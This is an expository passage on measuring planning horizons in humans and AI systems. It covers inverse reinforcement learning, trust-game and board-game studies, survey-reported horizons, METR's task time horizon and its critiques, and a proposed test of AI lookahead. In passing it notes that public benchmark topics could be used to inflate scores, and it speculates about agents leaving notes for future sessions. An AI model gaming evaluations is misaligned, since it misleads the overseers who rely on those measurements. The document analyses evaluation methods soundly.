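Cao and his co-authors also proved that two agents with the same reward function but different, known discount factors can be enough to identify the rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. The agents' actions must have sufficiently varied effects. Suppose one agent at the fork has γ = 0.5 and turns right 90% of the time, while another has γ = 0.9 and turns right 98% of the time. Let x be the extra immediate reward for turning right and y the extra reward at the next step. Then

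x + 0.5y = 2.20
x + 0.9y = 3.96

which gives x = 0 and y = 4.4, so the whole advantage of turning right comes at the next step.

This no longer works if the observer doesn't know the discount factors. Any two different discount factors would fit the same behaviour at this fork. For example, 0.1 and 0.2 fit it exactly, with x = 0.44 and y = 17.6.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied this problem for several experts who share a goal but have different, unknown horizons. In one example, taking intensive care patients off a ventilator, they interpret a more aggressive approach as a sign of a lower discount factor because it prioritises immediate changes in the patient's condition. They show that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits the experts' behaviour, or one that fits may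 still be wrong.

They developed two methods that estimate the shared reward function and each expert's discount factor together. They found that in practice, with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors could explain everyone's behaviour, so it is often possible to recover both the reward function and the discount factors. But the methods rely on the experts having the same goal. If one doctor takes patients off ventilators sooner because she worries more about infection, the methods could mistake her different priorities for a shorter horizon.

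Most methods also assume exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that a few earlier papers allowed for hyperbolic discounting but didn't formally establish how much an observer could learn about the rewards.

### How many moves ahead does a player look?

Researchers estimate how many steps ahead a person plans by modelling players with different planning depths and finding which depth best predicts the person's choices. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2018) applied this method to 195 pairs of people who played a ten-round trust game.

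In each round, one player, the investor, receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to the other, the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor sends all 20 and the trustee returns half of the 60, both finish the round with 30.

A trustee who wants only money and considers only the present round should return nothing. One who looks further ahead may at first return more than a fair share to encourage larger investments, then take advantage of the investor. But a trustee might also be generous out of fairness. Many trustees split the money evenly in the last round, when generosity can no longer earn them anything. The model therefore includes how much a player dislikes getting more than their partner, and how far they reason about what the partner is thinking.

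Hula and his co-authors modelled each player with a planning depth of 0, 2 or 7 further rounds. They used 2 to represent depths of one to three, and 7 to represent depths of four to nine, because players within each range behave similarly. For each player, they picked the combination of settings that made the player's choices most likely. On average, the fitted models gave a player's choice in each round a probability of about 31%, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five options.

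In tests on simulated players whose settings were known, the method recovered the dislike of unfairness very reliably. Its biggest mistake was to classify investors with a planning depth of 7 as having a depth of 2 when their trustee had a depth of 2. Such a trustee tries to exploit the investor too early, which leaves a far-sighted investor with no advantage over a short-sighted one, so the two make similar choices.

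This makes one result with real players hard to interpret. Investors had shorter fitted horizons when their trustee had borderline personality disorder, or came from a comparison group with lower socio-economic status, than when they played anonymous trustees from the main control group. These investors may have planned just as far ahead, but their choices may not have revealed it. Hula and colleagues also suggest that investors may plan less far ahead with an erratic partner, since planning takes effort.

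The model can't fully separate lookahead depth from goal horizon either. It fixes γ at 1 and gives no weight to rewards beyond the planning depth, so it can't distinguish a player who doesn't foresee round eight from one who foresees it but doesn't care about it. It would probably assign a short depth to an impatient player with excellent foresight.

Board games reduce this problem, because players usually want to win however many moves it takes. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which players try to get four in a row on a four-by-nine board. The rules are simple, but the game has about 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

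Their model gives each position a rough score based on patterns such as three pieces in a row, then explores the most promising continuations. It discards moves that look bad and sometimes misses a pattern, as people do. The researchers define planning depth as the length of the sequence of best moves for both sides that the model has found when its search ends. In games between 40 people, the fitted model correctly predicted 41% of the moves held out from fitting. It also partly predicted how long players thought and where they looked.

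In another experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their fitted depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or about one move in total. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. People played faster in later sessions, so the greater depth didn't come from taking longer. Depth also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games.

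To check that they were measuring planning, van Opheusden and colleagues gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Fitted depth increased with the time limit, as it should if depth reflects how much a player calculates. The participants' play didn't get stronger, however, possibly because they also overlooked more patterns with more time.

The fitted depths were typically between four and six moves, more than participants described and more than earlier studies had found. They are high partly because the model often keeps searching after it has effectively made its decision, whereas people tend to stop. A version that stops earlier gives lower depths, but players' choices don't show exactly when they stop thinking. The increase in depth with experience appears at a range of stopping points, so it is more reliable than the absolute number of moves.

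A researcher can also design problems that require a particular planning depth. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people drew a path on their phones to collect every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some problems but led to a dead end in others, where people had to plan up to eight gems ahead. Someone who regularly solves problems that require planning five gems ahead can presumably plan that far, though they might not when they don't have to.

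These depths are in different units, so they aren't directly comparable. Someone who plans seven rounds ahead in the trust game doesn't necessarily look further ahead than someone who plans five moves ahead in a board game.

### Can people report their own horizons?

Researchers often use financial surveys to ask people which time period matters most to them when they plan their saving and spending, and treat the answer as each person's planning horizon. This assumes that one horizon covers all of a person's financial decisions. The assumption is somewhat reasonable, since money someone spends can't also be saved for retirement.

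*Everything in Its Own Time* (Bruine de Bruin, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of people's planning horizons for financial decisions across the United States. In the third, the median horizon was shortest for spending, followed by saving, investing and retirement. An earlier poster by the same team, *Time Horizons Vary Between Financial Decisions* (Bruine de Bruin, Chin and colleagues, 2023), gives some of the figures. Among 609 people, the median answer was "next few months" for spending and "next few years" for saving.

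Someone can therefore have several financial horizons at once. To predict a decision, an observer needs to know which horizon applies to it. Short horizons, such as those for spending, often predicted financial outcomes better than long ones did, though in the third study short and long horizons may each have provided information that the other did not.

People can give different answers for different parts of their lives even if they care about the same stretch of the future in all of them. A woman who cares about her retirement may plan her grocery shopping one month at a time, because looking further ahead wouldn't change what she buys. Her answer about spending would then describe her lookahead depth for that task, not her goal horizon.

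The answer choices also have a large effect on the horizon people report. Zimmerman, Chin and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Question Design Matters*, asked 5,175 Americans the same question about saving and spending, but randomly varied the answers they could choose from. One list ran from less than a week to longer than the next year, and another from the next year or less to longer than 20 years. By their estimates, about 17% of people given the first list reported a horizon of more than a year, compared with about 71% of those given the second. Among people who wrote their own answer, the share was just over a third.

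The answer options also changed what people thought others would answer, so they may have taken the list as a hint about what was normal. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that people may partly construct a horizon when asked for one. The answers are still somewhat informative, because with every version of the question, people who reported longer horizons were less likely to have had financial hardship and more likely to have emergency savings. But the exact number of years is not very reliable, which matters because some financial advisers use it to recommend investments. On one adviser's form, a client who answers four and a half years could be advised to hold only bonds and similar assets, while one who answers five and a half could be advised to put 40% in stocks.

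A short reported horizon can reflect a short life expectancy rather than impatience. Liu, James and Sun report in *Financial planning time horizon and end-of-life mortality expectations* that older Americans' financial horizons depend strongly on how long they expect to live. An 85-year-old who plans five years ahead may value each of her remaining years as much as a 40-year-old who plans thirty years ahead.

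### Changing one thing at a time

An experimenter can often find out why an agent appears to have a short horizon by changing the situation and seeing whether its choice changes. The table compares three agents that would all make the earlier choice of 10 now over 50 in five steps: an impatient agent with γ = 0.7, a patient agent that thinks it has a 15% chance of getting the later reward, and a patient, trusting agent that looks only four steps ahead.

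| Change | Impatient agent | Distrustful agent | Agent that looks four steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Takes 10 |
| The 50 arrives after four steps | Waits | Takes 10 | Waits |
| The later reward is 100 instead of 50 | Waits | Waits | Takes 10 |
| The experimenter guarantees payment | Takes 10 | Waits | Takes 10 |
| The agent has more time to think | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | May wait |

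Bringing the 50 forward by one step raises its value to the impatient agent from 8.4 to 12. Doubling the later reward also works for the distrustful agent, because a 15% chance of 100 is worth 15. Doubling it has no effect on the agent that looks four steps ahead, because that agent ignores any reward at step five, however large.

The distrustful agent in this example doubts the promise itself, so a shorter wait doesn't reassure it. If it instead feared a constant risk at each step, like the robot that might break down, the experimenter couldn't distinguish it from an impatient agent by changing the delay. The experimenter would have to change the risk, for instance by putting the reward in a locked box that the agent can see.

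An experimenter can also change the announced number of rounds, as in the horizon task. A player who considers only the next three rounds should make the same first move whether told the game will last ten rounds or twenty. If a player's first move changes in the longer game, they must have considered the number of rounds, although they may have used a rule of thumb rather than planned all twenty. An unchanged first move reveals little about their horizon, because the same move may be best in both games.

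Giving an agent more time tests whether it failed to work out the consequences, but only if it uses the time to look further ahead. In van Opheusden's experiment, players with more time seemed to plan more deeply but played no better. An experimenter who looked only at their results could have wrongly concluded that the extra time did not affect their planning.

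## How far ahead do AI systems plan, and how could that be measured?

People who ask how far ahead AI systems plan often cite METR's task time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced. It measures how long a task a system can finish at a given success rate, usually 50%, with the task's length defined as the time it takes human experts. A system can score well on this measure without planning far ahead or giving any weight to what happens after the task.

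### How does METR calculate it?

For most of 2026, METR used a version of its task suite with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest tasks might be to find a fact on the web, and a longer one might be to train a classifier. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

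Each AI system gets the same instructions, with six attempts at every task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1−p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. A more capable system has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

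Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

| Human time for the task | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 98% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

These chances are averages over tasks that differ a lot. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

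### How precise are the figures?

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for successive models. They rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true value could be less than a working day or more than a working week. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR needs many tasks that a system fails to find where its success rate drops to half, and it was running out of them. A METR researcher who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence counted 19 tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned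 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The trend is much easier to measure than any one model's horizon, because an error of a factor of two matters little when horizons range from seconds to hours across models. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but he stood by the long-run trend of doubling every six to seven months. More recent models have improved faster than that.

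*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results that METR released in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a press report on them. METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the added tasks, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

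### Why isn't this a planning horizon?

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not necessarily how long the system works on it. METR explains that AI systems are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

They don't describe lookahead depth either. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, and a system picks each step by a good rule without considering any later step. At every step it has a 1% chance of making a mistake that ruins the task. It gets through n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls to a half at about 69 steps. If engineers reduce its error rate to 0.1%, the probability falls to a half at about 693 steps. Its horizon is now ten times as long, but it still looks only one step ahead. The same arithmetic gives the number of steps that hold half of a discounting agent's weight, but here 0.99 is the chance of avoiding a mistake, not a measure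 of how much the system cares about the future.

A system that plans well can still fail at short tasks for other reasons. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because the models saw the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen is about two minutes, according to the January note, but the model probably doesn't think two minutes ahead about coffee and hours ahead about code.

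The measure also doesn't capture goal horizons. A METR task ends when the program scores the answer. A system whose only goal is a high score would get the same result as one whose goal is to write code that is still useful in ten years, if they were equally capable and both tried their best.

Long tasks may still require some planning. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program, which requires memory at least as much as foresight, because each fix reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

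The Planned Obsolescence post points out that several people can't usefully share an hour's debugging, but they can divide a month-long project into parts and work on them at the same time. If every long project can be divided this way, a system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size, with some copies managing the work and others doing it. The author doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. Whoever divided the project would still have to plan six months ahead, but most of the workers wouldn't.

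### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Scholl (2025), in *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, doubts that time can measure the difficulty of very different tasks. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it doesn't seem meaningful to say that Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard. Tasks can be difficult because they require physical effort, calculation, persuasion or a new idea, and a minute of one isn't equivalent to a minute of another.

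Scholl's second objection is that METR's tasks have precise instructions and answers that a program can check. Developers can train systems on this kind of task, so scores may overstate what the systems can do on other tasks. For many important problems, nobody knows in advance what a solution would look like. Scholl therefore doubts that the trend can predict when AI will transform the world, and compares the attempt to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

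One reader replied that a trend can be reliable before anyone has a theory of it. Scholl accepts that in principle but thinks the case for this trend is weak.

A co-author of the METR paper also replied, pointing to four checks in the paper: leaving out the shortest tasks, trying another set of software problems, testing systems on real issues from METR's own code, and rating the tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as having to coordinate with others in real time. Systems did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. Scholl still found the checks too narrow. The tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8, whereas METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

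The checks are decent evidence that the trend holds for self-contained software work. They don't cover the kind of problem Scholl had in mind, and the poor results on designing tests in November suggest the distinction matters.

The January note concedes to critics that anything a program can grade can also be used for training, and that it's hard to make gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance. It also mentions an OpenAI test built from paid freelance jobs, in which a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. The note's author would have expected price to be a decent guide to the hours involved, and he doesn't know why it wasn't.

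### Other problems with the number

Nguyen and Fithian found that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

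Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar. The objection matters for any work where mistakes have serious consequences. The system in the table above has a horizon of four hours at a 50% success rate but only about five minutes at 98%.

However, METR can't simply report a 99% horizon. According to an estimate in the January note, it would need around 300 varied tasks at each length, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design errors, a perfect system would succeed on only 98% and appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

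The sample has only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, according to *how to game the metr plot*, and their topics are public. A developer who trained a model on those topics could improve its score considerably, perhaps without meaning to. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the people who supplied the human completion times were a small and biased group, that none of the original tasks involved dealing with other agents, and that very few penalized mistakes.

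Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and argues that systems can handle much shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart implies. Naam finds that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had predicted from the chart. METR had itself warned that a two-hour task in its suite is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what an experienced colleague could.

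### Does a system stay on course?

Completing a long task also depends on *coherence*. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, defines this as keeping one's actions consistent with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan. A system loses coherence when it forgets an earlier decision, drifts from its goal or contradicts itself. The survey distinguishes coherence from long-term memory, which only means that information remains available later. A system might store all its past decisions and still act against them.

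Researchers can test whether a system loses coherence over long tasks by varying the number of steps while keeping each step equally hard. Suppose a system finishes 37% of its 100-step tasks, which is what a constant 1% error rate per step would give. At that rate, it would finish about 13% of 200-step tasks. If it finishes only 5%, it must be making errors more often on the later steps. It might be losing track of its goal, or it might have run out of room for the record of its earlier steps.

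Chen and colleagues also emphasise the *harness*, the software around a model that runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps. The same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness. A task time horizon therefore measures a model and its harness together, and a company could lengthen it without changing the model.

### Do language models look ahead?

A system's choices can show whether it plans ahead when the best first move depends on what happens later. In the earlier coin game, the reasoning models correctly changed their first flip when the number of rounds changed, but not when the prompt told them to answer quickly. The demonstration was small, but it suggests that some models can plan a few steps ahead when they have room to write out their reasoning.

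A model might also look ahead without writing anything down. To test for this, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, can first check whether its internal activity lets them predict a move or word that comes several steps later. A successful prediction could just mean that the activity reflects the present situation, so they then alter the activity and see whether the network behaves differently before it reaches that later step.

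Suppose a model is writing a line of verse that has to rhyme with "moon", and its activity at the start of the line already indicates "spoon". Researchers can test whether this planned ending affects the rest of the line by replacing that pattern of activity with the one for "June". If the whole line changes, so that it is about summer weather instead of cutlery, the model was using the ending to choose the earlier words. If only the last word changes, the rhyme was represented in advance but didn't affect the words before it. The result applies only to that line of verse, and the same model might plan much further ahead in a game of chess or not at all.

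### How far ahead do they care?

An experimenter can offer a language model the same choices between sooner and later rewards that psychologists offer people, and fit a discount factor to its answers. But a model that picks $100 in ten months over $80 today won't receive either amount. It may be predicting what a typical person would choose, or what a financial adviser would recommend.

The experimenter should at least ask the question in several ways, by changing the wording, the order of the options and the role the model plays. As the previous section showed, a small shift in an agent's answers can double its estimated horizon. If rephrasing the question shifts a model's answers that much, the fitted discount factor reflects the prompt more than the model. People's reported horizons also depend on how the question is asked, so some instability doesn't prove that a model has no preferences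 about time.

A system's behavior while it works is probably better evidence of how far ahead it plans. For example, a coding agent might spend part of a session writing notes that only a later session could use, although nobody asked for them and they don't affect its score. This could mean that its goals extend beyond the session, but it could also be a habit copied from human programmers.

### A test with payoffs 1, 10 and 100 steps away

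An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same task with the reward at several distances and varying who plans and who does the work. Suppose an agent owns a part that it can either sell immediately for 20 points or put on a conveyor belt. The belt carries the part through 1, 10 or 100 machines, one per step, after which the part is worth 100 points.

In the first version, the experimenter tells the agent what the part will be worth, and the belt runs by itself. The agent doesn't need to foresee or do anything, so if it trusts the experimenter, its choice depends only on how much it values later points. In the second version, the agent gets a description of what each machine does and has to work out the final value itself. In the third, it knows the final value but has to operate every machine, and one mistake ruins the part.

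The table shows when three agents would use the belt. The first has a discount factor of 0.9. The second values all points equally but can work out only five steps ahead. The third is patient and foresees everything, but it knows that it makes a mistake 3% of the time when it operates a machine.

| Agent | Told the value, belt runs itself | Has to work out the value | Has to operate the machines |
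|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 1 and 10 steps | 1 and 10 steps | 1 and 10 steps |
| Looks five steps ahead | All three | 1 step only | All three |
| Makes mistakes | All three | All three | 1 and 10 steps |

The impatient agent values the distant 100 points at 90, 35 and 0.003, so it sells when the belt has 100 machines, whichever version it faces. The agent that makes mistakes has a 74% chance of getting a part through ten machines but only a 5% chance of getting it through a hundred, so it expects fewer than 5 points from the longest belt and sells. If it didn't know about its mistakes, it would start the longest belt and nearly always fail. That failure would shorten its task time horizon, even though it foresees and cares about what happens all the way to the end.

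Three distances give only a rough estimate of an agent's horizon. If an agent discounts exponentially and uses the ten-step belt but not the hundred-step one in the first version, its effective horizon could be anywhere from about 7 to 63 steps. Adding a belt with 30 machines would split that range at about 19 steps.

The experimenter should also include belts that leave the part worth only 5 points. A language model that has learned to recommend patience might choose the belt every time, and without these cases it would look like a perfectly patient agent. For the second version, the experimenter should compare models that can write out their calculations with models that must answer at once, since a model may be able to plan a hundred steps when it writes out its calculations but only a few when it doesn't.

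If the prompt tells a model to finish with as many points as possible, a patient choice shows that the model can adopt a goal a hundred steps away when asked. To test whether it has such a goal without being asked, the experimenter would have to leave out that instruction and check whether the model's choices stay consistent when the story changes from machine parts to gardens or bank accounts.
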